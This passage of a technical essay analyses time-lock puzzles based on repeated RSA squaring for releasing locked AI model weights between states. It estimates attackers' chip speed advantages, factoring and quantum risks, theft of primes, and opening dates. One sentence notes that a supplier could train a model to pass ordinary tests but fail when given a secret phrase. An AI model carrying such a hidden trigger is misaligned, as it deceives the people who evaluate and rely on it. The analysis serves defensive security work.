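One approach, which Daniel Bernstein developed with Jonathan Sorenson, represents a large number by its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, a chip using the primes 17, 19 and 29 can start from 9, the fourth number in the toy chain. Squaring 9 twice gives 6,561, whose remainders are 16, 6 and 7. The chip can look up each remainder in a small table of fourth powers, without computing the first square. The three remainders determine 6,561 because no other number below 17 × 19 × 29 = 9,367 shares them. The chip then reduces 6,561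 modulo 253 to get 236, the sixth number in the chain, having done two squarings with only one reduction by the modulus.

The disadvantage is that each squaring before the reduction doubles the number's length. For a 2,048-bit modulus, two squarings produce about 8,200 bits and three about 16,400, and the chip needs enough small primes to represent them. By a similar rough count to the one above, three squarings might take a little under 200 gates in a row, or about 65 per squaring instead of 130. But the circuit would be around ten times as large and its wires about three times as long, which could cancel much of the gain. The method might double the speed at best, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a chip for numbers of this size.

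Biryukov and colleagues used a different trick against MinRoot, and it also works in principle for repeated squaring. After seven squarings, the toy chain is at 36, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. Suppose the solver has already worked out that three squarings turn 2 into 3 and 3 into 236. Multiplying 3 × 3 × 236 × 236 and reducing modulo 253 gives 71, the result of the tenth squaring, so the solver skips the eighth and ninth results.

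Large remainders rarely split into small factors like this, so a solver has to multiply the number by many random values whose results it already knows and look for a product that splits. For MinRoot's 256-bit numbers, Biryukov and colleagues calculate that this could be 42 times as fast as ordinary squaring with about 25 million billion processors, each roughly the size of a circuit for modular multiplication. Another version would be 20 times as fast with about 540 million processors and a very large memory. These figures ignore communication time between processors, and the team doubts that anyone could build such a machine. The method would be far harder still to use on a 2,048-bit lock, because longer numbers split into small factors much less often.

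### Faster materials

Ordinary chips use silicon transistors, but other materials can switch faster. The Ethereum slides name seven alternatives, including gallium arsenide, silicon-germanium, carbon nanotubes, optical circuits and rapid single flux quantum logic. The last is a superconducting technology that represents bits as tiny magnetic pulses in circuits cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero.

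The slides dismiss all seven in one line as "not manufacturable for millions of gates". They offer no evidence, and the project's security depended on attackers not having such hardware. But they are right about the scale. A 2,048-bit squaring involves about 2.1 million products of two bits, and a fully parallel circuit needs at least one gate for each product, plus more gates to add them.

A solver could use a smaller circuit made of faster gates and process the number in pieces. If the circuit holds only a twentieth of the products, it has to make twenty passes, so its gates would have to be roughly twenty times as fast to match silicon. Spreading the work over many small chips would avoid the repeated passes, but signals would have to travel between chips during every squaring. So a record switching speed for a few gates doesn't show that a whole squaring would be fast.

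No one appears to have demonstrated a squaring circuit for lock-sized numbers in any of these technologies, so any speed advantage from them is conjecture. A supplier can reasonably leave them out of its main estimate for a lock of a few years, but leaving them out is harder to justify for a lock of several decades, since manufacturing could improve a great deal in that time.

### How far ahead a state could be

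If the supplier uses Cryptophage's FPGA as its reference, which takes 66 nanoseconds per squaring, the speed advantage *r* is 66 divided by the solver's time per squaring in nanoseconds. Based on the evidence, *r* has the following values for a 2,048-bit modulus.

| Basis | Time per squaring | Speed advantage (*r*) | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 66 ns | 1 | Measured |
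| Öztürk and colleagues' chip estimate | 5 ns | 13 | Simulated in design software |
| Ethereum's planned chip | 2 ns | 33 | Design goal |
| MinRoot chip, scaled up by gate count | 1.3 ns | 50 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with further optimisation | 0.4 ns | 150 | Conjectured |
| Fastest attacker in Ethereum's plan | 0.2 ns | 330 | Safety assumption |
| Twelve gates in a row | 0.12 ns | 550 | Proven depth, inferred gate delay |

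The value of 150 rests on a remark by Supranational's team to Biryukov and colleagues that a better layout, a newer manufacturing process and larger lookup tables might make the MinRoot chip up to three times as fast. It is unknown whether a chip for numbers eight times as long could gain as much, since its wires would be harder to shorten.

Ethereum's planners assumed that for five years no attacker would be more than ten times as fast as their own chip, and Supranational gives the same factor as an example. A chip ten times as fast as a 2-nanosecond chip would take 0.2 nanoseconds per squaring, which is only enough time for a signal to pass through about twenty gates in a row. The planners chose the factor as a margin that an attacker should never exceed, so it is little help in estimating what an attacker could build.

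The most plausible range for a state with a custom chip is therefore about 13 to 50. The lower end is right if the design software was right, and the upper end is right if longer wires would slow a much larger circuit only a little. A value of 150 would require improvements that engineers consider possible but haven't shown for RSA squaring. Higher values would require a chip closer to the theoretical minimum than any known design.

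The figures for planned and existing chips are based on 16- and 12-nanometre processes, which were behind the best available when Biryukov and colleagues published their paper in 2024. A state with access to a leading factory could order chips with faster gates today, so the upper half of the range deserves more weight than the lower.

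## Opening or spoiling the lock without faster squaring

A chip fifty times as fast as Cryptophage's FPGA still has to do every squaring in the chain, but someone who finds a mathematical shortcut, factors the modulus or obtains the primes can avoid that work. A larger *t* does not protect the supplier against any of these. The recipient, meanwhile, risks doing all the squarings only to find rubbish in the file.

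### A shortcut through the chain

The lock depends on the repeated squaring assumption. Freitag and Komargodski (2023), in *The Cost of Statistical Security in Proofs for Repeated Squaring*, state it roughly as follows: given only the starting number, *t* and the modulus, it is hard to find the end of the chain in less time than *t* squarings take, even with many processors. Wesolowski and Williams proved a minimum depth for one squaring, but nobody has proved one for the whole chain. Two papers from 2020 prove the weaker result that certain kinds of shortcut would also factor the modulus.

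In *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, Katz, Loss and Xu consider a solver that can make new numbers only by multiplying or inverting numbers it already has. It can do any number of these operations at once but must show how it made each number. One round of multiplication can at most double the largest exponent, so a solver that starts from 2 can reach at most 2^512 in nine rounds. The tenth squaring in the toy chain gives 2^1,024. If the solver still produces the correct answer, 71, after nine rounds, it must have found a smaller exponent that leaves the same remainder.

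The supplier's shortcut shows why this reveals the primes. The supplier computed 71 as 2^144, and the difference between the two exponents, 1,024 − 144 = 880, is a multiple of φ(253) = 220. Any such multiple is enough to factor the modulus. Halving 880 until the result is odd gives 55, and 2^55 leaves a remainder of 208 when divided by 253. The square of 208 leaves a remainder of 1, so 208² − 1 = 207 × 209 is a multiple of 253. Neither 207 nor 209 is a multiple of 253, so each must be divisible by one of the primes: 207 = 9 × 23 and 209 = 19 × 11. With larger numbers a solver may have to try several starting numbers, but the work is still trivial, so within these rules anyone who can save even one squaring can factor *n*.

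The theorem requires that (*p* − 1)/2 and (*q* − 1)/2 are also prime, as they are for 11 and 23, and that the starting number is a square. A supplier can easily arrange both.

Rotem and Segev (2020) proved a similar result for solvers that can add as well as multiply but cannot look at the digits of the numbers. Katz and colleagues consider the two results incomparable because their own solver can look at the digits but cannot add.

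A real solver can do both. Aggarwal and Maurer, in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*, proved the corresponding result for RSA encryption, which also uses a product of two secret primes. They concluded that any attack that avoids factoring has to manipulate the particular bits of the numbers. Computers do this routinely, so many kinds of attack remain possible. For example, Biryukov and colleagues attacked MinRoot by splitting remainders into small factors. Rotem and Segev's solver could not detect those factors, and Katz and colleagues' solver could not introduce small factors that it had not built from the starting number. The method looks hopeless against a 2,048-bit lock, but neither theorem shows that it is.

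Katz and colleagues also found that they could not relax their rules much. If the solver only has to state the final exponent, without the steps that led to it, a solver with a shortcut could report 2^*t*, which is already public and reveals nothing about the primes. They prove that under these looser rules no argument can derive the safety of the chain from the difficulty of factoring, unless factoring is easy.

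The 1996 recipe publishes *K* + *b*, where *b* is the end of the chain, and this creates another gap between the theorem and the lock. If *K* has 256 bits and *b* has 2,048, adding *K* rarely changes more than about the lowest 256 bits, so anyone can read the rest of *b* from the published sum. The theorem is about computing *b* from scratch, so it does not cover a solver who already has seven eighths of it. Katz and colleagues say their proof does not seem to extend even to showing that *b* is hard to tell from a random number. Nobody appears to have turned this into an attack, and the supplier can avoid the problem by hashing *b* and masking *K* with the output.

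A 2026 attack on RSA shows that large speedups are possible outside the scope of such theorems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, researchers in San Diego and Nancy can do what a 2,048-bit private key does in about 2^90 operations without factoring the modulus, compared with 2^112 for factoring it. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that they carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key in 1,380 core-years (years of running one processor core). Factoring that key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. The work had not yet passed peer review.

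The attack needs a device that holds the private key and applies it to an enormous number of inputs chosen by the attacker. A time lock contains no such device, but a supplier would create one if it also used the modulus for digital signatures.

Each lock should also have its own modulus, because solvers can multiply the answers to two locks that share one to get the answer to a third. In the toy lock, ten squarings lead from 2 to 71 and from 3 to 26. Anyone who knows both results can multiply 71 by 26 and reduce the product modulo the lock's modulus to get 75, the answer for a lock that starts from 6, without squaring anything.

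If somebody published a shortcut, the supplier would read about it or see somebody solve the remaining milestones of CSAIL2019 in quick succession. A state that found one would have good reason to keep it secret. It could read the weights without building a squaring machine, and the supplier might not notice until the recipient started using the model.

### Doing without the number theory

A chain of hashes has no modulus to factor and would avoid most of these worries, but it is subject to the limit mentioned earlier. *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model*, by Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, proves that if the supplier evaluates an idealised hash function *m* times to make a puzzle, a solver with enough machines needs only about *m* rounds of hashing to open it.

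The simpler of their two attacks works like this. The solver runs the ordinary solving program but makes up a random value whenever the program asks for a hash. Then it computes the true hashes of all the inputs that came up, in parallel, and runs the program again with those filled in. A made-up value can mislead the program only if the supplier used the same input when making the puzzle, and each of these *m* inputs can do so only once. All but *m* of the runs are therefore as good as honest ones. (The proof counts only rounds of hashing and treats all other computation as free, so it does not show that a real machine would finish sooner.)

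Mahmoody and colleagues also show that it is still possible to make a puzzle with *m* hashes run in parallel that takes *m* hashes in a row to solve. The same method works with chains of hashes. The supplier starts many short chains from random numbers, runs them all at once, and encrypts the start of each chain with the end of the one before. With 3,650 machines, it could make a ten-year lock in a day. But each machine would have to be as fast as the recipient's best hashing chip, so the supplier would need thousands of custom chips where the recipient needs one. With squaring, the supplier can use the trapdoor to make the same lock in about a second.

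*Time Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015) notes that squaring had been the only candidate for a time-lock puzzle in the 22 years since May's proposal. It describes a way to build such puzzles from more general cryptographic tools, but nobody appears to have used these newer puzzles for a lock of several years. *Challenges in Timed-Cryptography* (Eldefrawy, Terner and Yung) states that the foundations of the subject are still not well understood.

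### Factoring the modulus

Anyone who factors *n* can repeat the supplier's calculation in about a second, whether *t* was chosen to give a delay of ten days or a thousand years. A short modulus is therefore useless. Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs* factors a 100-digit number in less than a minute on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

For larger numbers, the best known factoring method is the number field sieve. It first collects billions of relations between numbers, and thousands of machines can share this work because each relation can be found independently. A rich state can therefore speed up factoring by spending more on ordinary computers, which would be little help with squaring.

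The public factoring records come from a list of challenge numbers. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, using 2,700 core-years of computation according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he moved the existing software to graphics chips, with AI coding agents doing part of the programming. This made the search for relations about ten times cheaper without a new algorithm. The main computation took two weeks. In the same month, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026), Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896 with help from the company's AI model, Claude.

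| Number | Length | Factored | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days, about $414,000 |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | up to 2,048 GPUs |

These numbers are less than half as long as the modulus of LCS35, and the difficulty of factoring rises steeply with length. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit modulus, the length of RSA-260, at a security level of 74 bits, meaning that factoring it is about as hard as trying 2^74 keys. The usual levels are 112 bits for a 2,048-bit modulus and 128 bits for a 3,072-bit one. By this measure, factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take 2^38 (about 270 billion) times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and a 3,072-bit modulus would take 2^54 times as much. At Lu's prices, factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would cost around $114 quadrillion,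 roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. The security levels are rounded conventions, so these estimates are meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

However, the cost of factoring falls over time. If it halves every two years, a state willing to spend $100 billion on one lock would have to wait about 40 years before it could afford to factor a 2,048-bit modulus, and about 72 years for a 3,072-bit one. Another tenfold improvement in software like Lu's would shorten either wait by six or seven years. So against known methods, 2,048 bits look ample for a ten-year lock but leave little margin for a 35-year one. A longer modulus hardly slows a custom chip, so a supplier gives up little by choosing 3,072 bits.

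A state can do some of the factoring work before it sees the modulus. *Breaking RSA Generically Is Equivalent to Factoring, with Preprocessing*, by Dachman-Soled, Loss and O'Neill, cites earlier work in which precomputation made the best factoring methods significantly faster. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, says that AI agents at Google DeepMind found a way to factor many 1,024-bit keys together that makes each additional key 30 times cheaper to factor than with earlier techniques. So keeping the modulus secret until the handover delays a hard-wired squaring chip but gives less protection against factoring.

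A new algorithm could overturn all these estimates, and in November 2026 many people thought one had arrived. In a blog comment that he later struck out, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he had heard many rumours of an AI company having a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, one whose running time grows fairly slowly with the length of the number. He added that he did not know how much to believe the rumours. Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard from several people about a break of 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review.

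Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned lattice-based encryption, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, not RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, calls the claims that somebody had broken RSA false. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) points out that even a real polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow for keys of practical size.

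The rumour is worrying for a supplier because outsiders could not tell for days whether it was true. A sudden jump in the factoring records would be a warning, but a secret method would not show up in them. Even a supplier that learned of a break could not take back a puzzle the recipient had already copied, whereas a bank could change its keys. The new encryption standards would not help either, because they replace RSA for encrypting and signing and contain no time-lock puzzle.

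A large quantum computer could factor *n* with Shor's algorithm, which runs in polynomial time, and then open the lock at once, whatever *t* is. Martin describes quantum computers that could do this as a technology of the future, but estimates of the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) required have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take 20 million noisy qubits. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered this to fewer than a million, running for less than a week. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would delay a quantum computer far less than it would delay ordinary computers. A supplier that wants a lock to last for decades is therefore also relying on quantum hardware to improve slowly, and it can infer little about a rival's secret programme from its own progress.

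### Primes that somebody kept

The last step of Rivest's recipe is to erase *p* and *q*, but the recipient cannot check that the supplier did so. A supplier that keeps them gains little, since it already has the weights. The main risk is that someone steals the primes. The weights of a large model may fill a terabyte, which is hard to smuggle out of a guarded building, but a 1,024-bit prime has 309 digits and fits on a slip of paper. The key *K* and the number *b* are also short enough to fit, and a thief needs only *K*, *b* or one of the primes to open the lock.

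The supplier can remove this risk cheaply by erasing all of them. It might seem to need *K* in order to keep its promise on the agreed date, but it can send the weights themselves instead. Nothing small enough to smuggle would then open the file, provided the erasure was thorough and the primes came from a good source of randomness. (If an attacker can guess how the supplier's computer picked its random numbers, it can find the primes without stealing anything.)

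Theft of the primes would be hard to detect, because the recipient would end up with the same key that squaring produces. If the supplier noticed early use of the model, the recipient could claim to have built a very fast chip. If the supplier then demanded intermediate results from the chain of squarings as proof, the recipient could use the primes to compute those too.

The problem is more serious when several parties depend on one modulus. Suppose three states each lock a model for the other two, and use the same *n*, starting number and *t* so that a single chain opens all three. Whichever state generated *n* could read the other two models on the first day. To prevent this, they could generate the modulus together so that none of them learns the primes.

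Each party contributes a secret part of each prime. With two parties, Alice might choose 4 and 10 while Bob chooses 7 and 13. The primes are the sums, 4 + 7 = 11 and 10 + 13 = 23, and neither party knows them. The modulus is 4 × 10 + 4 × 13 + 7 × 10 + 7 × 13 = 253. Alice can compute the first product alone and Bob the last. They need a cryptographic protocol to compute the middle two and add up the total without revealing either party's numbers, and another to test whether both sums are prime. A spy must steal every party's secrets to recover the primes, but the parties can also recover them if they all collude.

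Generating a modulus jointly takes much more work than having a single supplier generate it. About one in 355 odd 1,024-bit numbers is prime. A single supplier can look for one prime and then the other, which takes about 710 attempts. Parties who cannot see the sums need both to be prime in the same attempt, which happens about once in 126,000 attempts. They can improve the odds by first discarding sums with small factors, but they must still exchange messages and check for cheating in every attempt. Biryukov and colleagues remark that joint generation has proved error-prone, which is unsurprising given these extra steps.

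The other drawback is specific to time locks. If nobody knows the primes, nobody can use the trapdoor to find the last number in the chain, which the parties need to lock anything. They would have to run the trapdoor calculation jointly as well. In the example, Alice knows that her parts add up to 14 and Bob knows that his add up to 20, and φ(253) is 254 − 14 − 20 = 220. They would have to reduce 2^*t* modulo this number without either of them learning it, which is possible in principle but requires another protocol that has to work without errors.

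### A file with the wrong contents

If the supplier of the toy lock publishes 19 instead of 18, the recipient does the same ten squarings and gets the key 201 instead of 200. Before the last squaring, 19 looks as plausible as 18. A dishonest supplier could collect whatever it was promised for the weights, and the recipient might not find out for ten years.

In the LCS35 message, Rivest hid a number that leads to the primes. A solver can use it to confirm that the squarings were right, but only after finishing them. If the message had been gibberish, it would have contained no such number, and Fabrot could not have told whether his computer had made a mistake or Rivest had cheated.

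Two states could have the same dispute, with the recipient claiming that the file was false and the supplier blaming the recipient's chips. If the recipient had kept proofs of its chain of squarings, such as Pietrzak's, it could show that it had squared correctly. A supplier that still had the primes could settle the dispute in a second, and this is the best honest reason for keeping them.

It would be better to rule out a malformed puzzle at the handover, which cryptographers do with timed commitments. The sender commits to a message, and the receiver can force the commitment open by squaring. In Katz and colleagues' version, the sender also supplies a proof that this will work, which the receiver can check quickly. Their construction locks the message under two different moduli and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both contain the same message without revealing it. The basic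 construction makes the sender do all the squarings too, but another lets the sender use the trapdoor. Abusalah and Avitabile's *Black-Box Timed Commitments from Time-Lock Puzzles* shows how to build such commitments from any time-lock puzzle and two other standard tools.

With a proof of this kind, the recipient knows on the first day that *t* squarings will produce a specific key, and the supplier cannot later claim that the key was different. But the proof covers only the key, so the supplier may still have used it to encrypt a terabyte of random numbers.

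The supplier could in principle extend the proof to the file, but this would take a great deal of computation. A common cipher such as AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the proof would have to cover the decryption of more than 60 billion blocks per terabyte. Even then, the recipient would know only that the key turns the file into a particular set of numbers. The recipient could not compare those numbers with the promised weights, because nobody outside the supplier has seen the weights. If the supplier opened a few randomly chosen pieces, the recipient would see numbers that could come from a much weaker model.

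The recipient cares about how the model behaves, so the supplier could try to prove that the locked weights give certain answers to certain questions. The supplier should have to commit to the file before learning the questions, or it could train a small model to answer just those. But such a proof must follow the model's arithmetic, and a large model does billions of multiplications, or more, for every word it writes. That much computation would limit the recipient to checking a few answers, and the supplier could still have trained the model to pass ordinary tests but fail when given a secret phrase.

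An inspection would require fewer resources. Experts from both sides could load the weights onto an isolated computer, test the model for a few days, encrypt the weights on the same machine, and check that the encrypted file is identical to the one the recipient takes home. They would have to trust that machine during the inspection, but no one would have to guard a key for ten years afterwards. However, the supplier would have to let the recipient's experts work beside a computer holding readable weights, years before the agreed date.

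## Estimating when a state with custom chips would open the lock

Sayadi and colleagues call these "step-lock" puzzles because they fix only the number of steps. To convert that number into an opening date, the supplier has to estimate the recipient's speed advantage, *r*, and the number of years, *D*, from the handover until the fast machine starts work.

Suppose a lock with a 2,048-bit modulus should last five years, with Cryptophage's FPGA as the reference machine. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so at 66 nanoseconds per squaring the lock needs *t* ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 squarings, thirty times as many as LCS35. Someone who starts such an FPGA on the day of the handover and never upgrades has *r* = 1 and finishes on the agreed date.

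### A chip that is ready at the handover

If a machine *r* times as fast as the reference starts on the first day, a lock of *T* years opens after

*T* / *r* years.

The five-year lock opens after 2.5 years if *r* is 2, one year if it is 5, six months if it is 10, and about five weeks if it is 50.

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for services that publish random numbers computed with a verifiable delay function. A participant whose machine is *r* times faster than everyone else's learns each number *T*(1 − 1/*r*) before they do. For locked weights, this is how early the recipient can read them, which is 4.5 years at *r* = 10 and 4.9 years at *r* = 50. A tenfold advantage removes nine tenths of the delay, so even an infinitely fast chip would gain only another six months.

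### A chip that arrives later

A recipient whose chip is not ready can run the reference machine in the meantime and move the half-finished chain to the chip after *D* years. As before, the lock then opens after

*D* + (*T* − *D*) / *r* years.

For the five-year lock, this gives the following opening times in years.

| Speed advantage (*r*) | Chip ready at the handover | Chip after 1 year | Chip after 2 years | Chip after 3.5 years |
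|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.65 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.06 | 3.53 |

In the two-year column, raising *r* from 10 to 50 brings the opening forward by less than three months, while getting the *r* = 10 chip a year sooner brings it forward by almost eleven.

Doubling the speed of a chip due after two years saves as much time as having it arrive eighteen months earlier if *r* = 2, two months earlier if *r* = 10, and eleven days earlier if *r* = 50. So above an advantage of about 10, the arrival date matters more than the speed. A recipient in a hurry would do better to accept a slower design that is finished sooner. For example, a chip with *r* = 10 that arrives after two years opens the lock three months before a chip with *r* = 50 that arrives after two and a half.

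Slow computing contributes so little that the recipient could leave the puzzle untouched while it waits for custom chips. At *r* = 50, two idle years would delay the opening by only two weeks, so the supplier can't conclude from inactivity that the recipient has given up.

The waiting time matters more if the recipient already has a machine faster than the reference. If this interim machine is *m* times as fast as the reference, the lock opens after *D* + (*T* − *mD*)/*r* years, provided the interim machine hasn't already finished. An FPGA design twice as fast as Cryptophage's, which looks possible, would finish the five-year lock by itself after 2.5 years, so a chip that took 3.5 years to develop would arrive too late to help.

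The same happens with short locks. A one-year lock opens on time if the recipient has only the reference machine and won't have its chip for two years. But if a chip with *r* = 13 is ready at the handover, the lock opens after four weeks.

### Setting the lock for the wrong machine

A supplier might test the puzzle on a good desktop computer, measure about 1.3 microseconds per squaring, and set *t* to about 1.2 × 10^14 for a five-year lock. The 2019 FPGA is 20 times as fast as that computer and would open the lock in about three months. A custom chip that needed 5 nanoseconds per squaring would open it in a week.

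Preparing the FPGA would add little to the three months. In *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, a 2020 talk, Peffers said his team solved LCS35 in about three months, apparently including the two months of computing. A recipient today can also start from published designs.

Multiplying the desktop speed by a safety factor helps only if the factor is large enough. Shang and Chen put the gain from specialised hardware at 2 to 10 times the speed of a simple program, and in one example assume a leading FPGA is 2.5 times as fast as an optimised program on a processor. These figures look too low compared with the measurements. The FPGA that solved LCS35 was about 14 times as fast as the best software test on a processor like Fabrot's. For a 1,024-bit modulus, *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, Grigor and colleagues, 2023) lists Pearson's FPGA at 38 million squarings per second and the fastest processor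 tested at 2.3 million, a factor of 17.

If a supplier took the top of Shang and Chen's range and set the lock for a machine ten times as fast as a desktop, an FPGA would still open it after 2.5 years, and a 5-nanosecond chip after ten weeks. Shang and Chen advise designers to revisit their estimates regularly. That works for a service that starts a new calculation every few seconds, but the supplier of a time lock has to get *t* right the first time.

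The opposite mistake is to set the lock for a chip that the recipient doesn't have, a risk Rivest took with CSAIL2019. To hold for five years against a chip with *r* = 10 running from the first day, the lock needs ten times as many squarings, about 2.4 × 10^16. The owner of a 2019 FPGA would need fifty years to open it, and the owner of Fabrot's desktop would need a thousand years.

Abadi and colleagues explain that a lock has to resist the strongest solver in the world until the chosen date, so every weaker solver waits longer. They give a function that calculates a particular machine's extra wait from the intended delay, the strongest solver's speed and the machine's details. In the example above, it would return 45 years for the FPGA owner. Even the original five-year lock, set for the FPGA, would take between 90 and 290 years on the ordinary processors they tested, which did between 262,000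 and 845,000 squarings per second with a 2,048-bit modulus.

This undermines the lock's purpose for a weak recipient, because the lock was supposed to guarantee access to the weights even if the supplier changed its mind. If the puzzle takes fifty years on the best machine the recipient can get, the recipient depends almost entirely on the supplier's promise to send the weights after five years. A strong recipient could open a lock set for the FPGA and read the weights within months. The supplier cannot fix both problems by changing *t*, because a larger value delays both recipients in the same proportion.

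Abadi and colleagues suggest that weak solvers hire strong ones. The sender first encrypts the message with a key that it gives directly to the recipient, so solving the puzzle gives the hired solver only an encrypted message. A program on a blockchain holds the fee and pays it only if a correct answer arrives before a deadline, which includes the extra time the solver's machine needs. For locked weights, this would let a country without custom chips use an ally's. It would also make the supplier's forecast easier, since every recipient could be about as fast as the fastest solver for hire. But a state with the best chip might refuse to rent it out, or might want to keep it secret.

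The blockchain projects planned to narrow the gap by selling everyone a fast chip. According to *Verifiable delay functions and attacks*, their scheme needed at least one honest participant whose hardware was at most an agreed factor slower than an attacker's. A time lock has no separate honest participant, because the recipient who should be able to open it on the agreed date is also the one who might open it early.

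Sayadi and colleagues try to remove the speed difference by tying the puzzle to one physical chip. Tiny manufacturing differences determine the chip's output for each input, so another chip of the same design gives different outputs. The sender gives the chip a randomly chosen input and derives the key from the output. The solver then has to try inputs on the same chip, one after another, until it finds the right one. A faster computer would not help, because only that chip produces the right outputs. However, researchers have often learned to predict the outputs of such chips with machine learning, and Sayadi and colleagues say that designing a chip that resists this is an open problem. They used their prototype to test only timing and error correction. A state that copied the chip or predicted its outputs could try many inputs at once, so this would be a risky replacement for squaring.

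### Machines that improve every year

The examples so far assume that the recipient gets one fast machine and keeps it. Rivest's program for LCS35 assumed an upgrade every year, and the supplier can reverse that calculation to find an opening date. Suppose the solver starts with advantage *r* and its speed grows by a fraction *g* each year. It then opens a lock of *T* years after

ln(1 + *gT*/*r*) / ln(1 + *g*) years,

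where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is exact for whole years and at most about a week late in between if *g* is 20%.

At 20% annual growth, an FPGA owner who starts with *r* = 1 opens the five-year lock after ln(2)/ln(1.2) = 3.8 years. Adding up the years gives the same answer, since the first three years complete 3.64 years of reference work and the remaining 1.36 take about nine and a half months at the fourth year's speed of 1.728. With *r* = 2, the lock opens after 2.2 years, compared with 2.5 without growth. With *r* = 10, it opens after six months, before the first upgrade, so growth makes no difference.

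If the fast machine arrives after *D* years, the supplier replaces *T* with *T* − *D* in the formula and adds *D* to the result. A chip with *r* = 10 that arrives after two years finishes less than four months later, so again the hardware has no time to improve.

Growth matters more for long locks and slow solvers. With the same 20% growth, the FPGA owner would open a 35-year lock after 11.4 years. With *r* = 10, that lock would open after 2.9 years, compared with 3.5 without growth.

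The 20% is only an example, and recent evidence does not point to smooth growth. Good software on ordinary processors became about 38% faster each year between 1999 and 2015. But the fastest processor that Abadi and colleagues tested, an Apple M1 Pro from 2021, did 845,000 squarings per second, only 11% more than Fabrot's processor from 2015. Faster software might have widened that gap. Custom chips would improve in jumps, since each generation requires a new development project.

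A supplier that allows for growth therefore still needs an estimate of *r*. If it assumes 20% annual growth when it sets the five-year lock, it raises *t* by about half, to 7.4 years of work for the 2019 FPGA, but a chip with *r* = 10 still opens the lock in nine months.

### Were intelligence agencies only slightly ahead?

In 1996, Rivest and colleagues assumed that intelligence agencies lead consumers by only "a small constant factor", which can now be tested against the speeds of FPGAs and custom chips. They were right that the factor is constant, in that it does not depend on the length of the chain. A chip with *r* = 10 opens either a one-year or a thirty-year lock in a tenth of the intended time.

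They were also largely right that a solver's total budget matters little. Ethereum's planned chip had a budget of at most $30 million, and once a state has paid for one good design, spending another billion dollars can buy only modest improvements.

But the factor is large. Cryptophage's FPGA was already 20 times as fast as Fabrot's desktop, and private individuals could use either machine. A custom chip 13 to 50 times as fast as that FPGA would be roughly 260 to 1,000 times as fast as the desktop. It would open a lock meant to take the desktop five years in between two days and a week.

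The estimate depends partly on who counts as a consumer. Anyone willing to rent and program an FPGA is much closer to a state's speed than someone with a home computer. Even then, a factor of 13 to 50 is too large for a lock meant to protect a lead of several years.

Rivest and colleagues foresaw one cause of such differences, noting that gallium arsenide gates are faster than silicon ones and that a puzzle's designer can do little about it. But FPGAs were faster because they did work in parallel within each squaring, not because they had faster gates.

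The claim may have been closer to the truth in 1996, when a chip had room for far fewer multipliers, but nobody outside the agencies knows what chips they had then. For a lock made today, the supplier should treat the claim as false.

### An estimate for a real state

The evidence on custom chips suggests that *r* is plausibly between 13 and 50, and more likely in the upper half of that range for a state that can use a leading factory. Other forecasts are near the lower end. Peffers expected a custom chip to need "single digit nanoseconds" per squaring and to be about ten times as fast as an FPGA. Gwern mentions that a chip could possibly solve LCS35 in about six days, which implies 6.5 nanoseconds per squaring and an *r* of about 10. These forecasts and Öztürk's estimate of 5 nanoseconds all seem to come from people connected with Cryptophage, so their agreement is weaker support than it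 looks.

The best public guide to the development time is Chia's chip, which took three and a half years. *D* may be shorter because it counts from the handover, and a state could start work as soon as negotiations begin, or earlier if it expects to receive locked weights from anyone. If it starts two years before the handover, *D* is 1.5 years. If it builds a chip that can load any modulus, *D* can be zero, although such a chip would be somewhat slower.

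For the five-year lock, the opening times are then as follows.

| Situation | *r* = 13 | *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ready at the handover | 4.6 months | 5 weeks |
| Chip ready, but only half as fast because it has to load the modulus | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| Chip project began two years before the handover | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Chip project began at the handover | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |

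The last two rows assume that the state uses the 2019 FPGA while it waits. If it doubled the FPGA's speed, it would open the lock after 2.5 years, before a chip ordered at the handover arrived. Keeping the modulus secret until the handover also protects the supplier less than it seems to. A chip that can load any modulus would need to be only about 1.4 times as fast as the FPGA to open the lock within three and a half years, about when a hard-wired chip would arrive.

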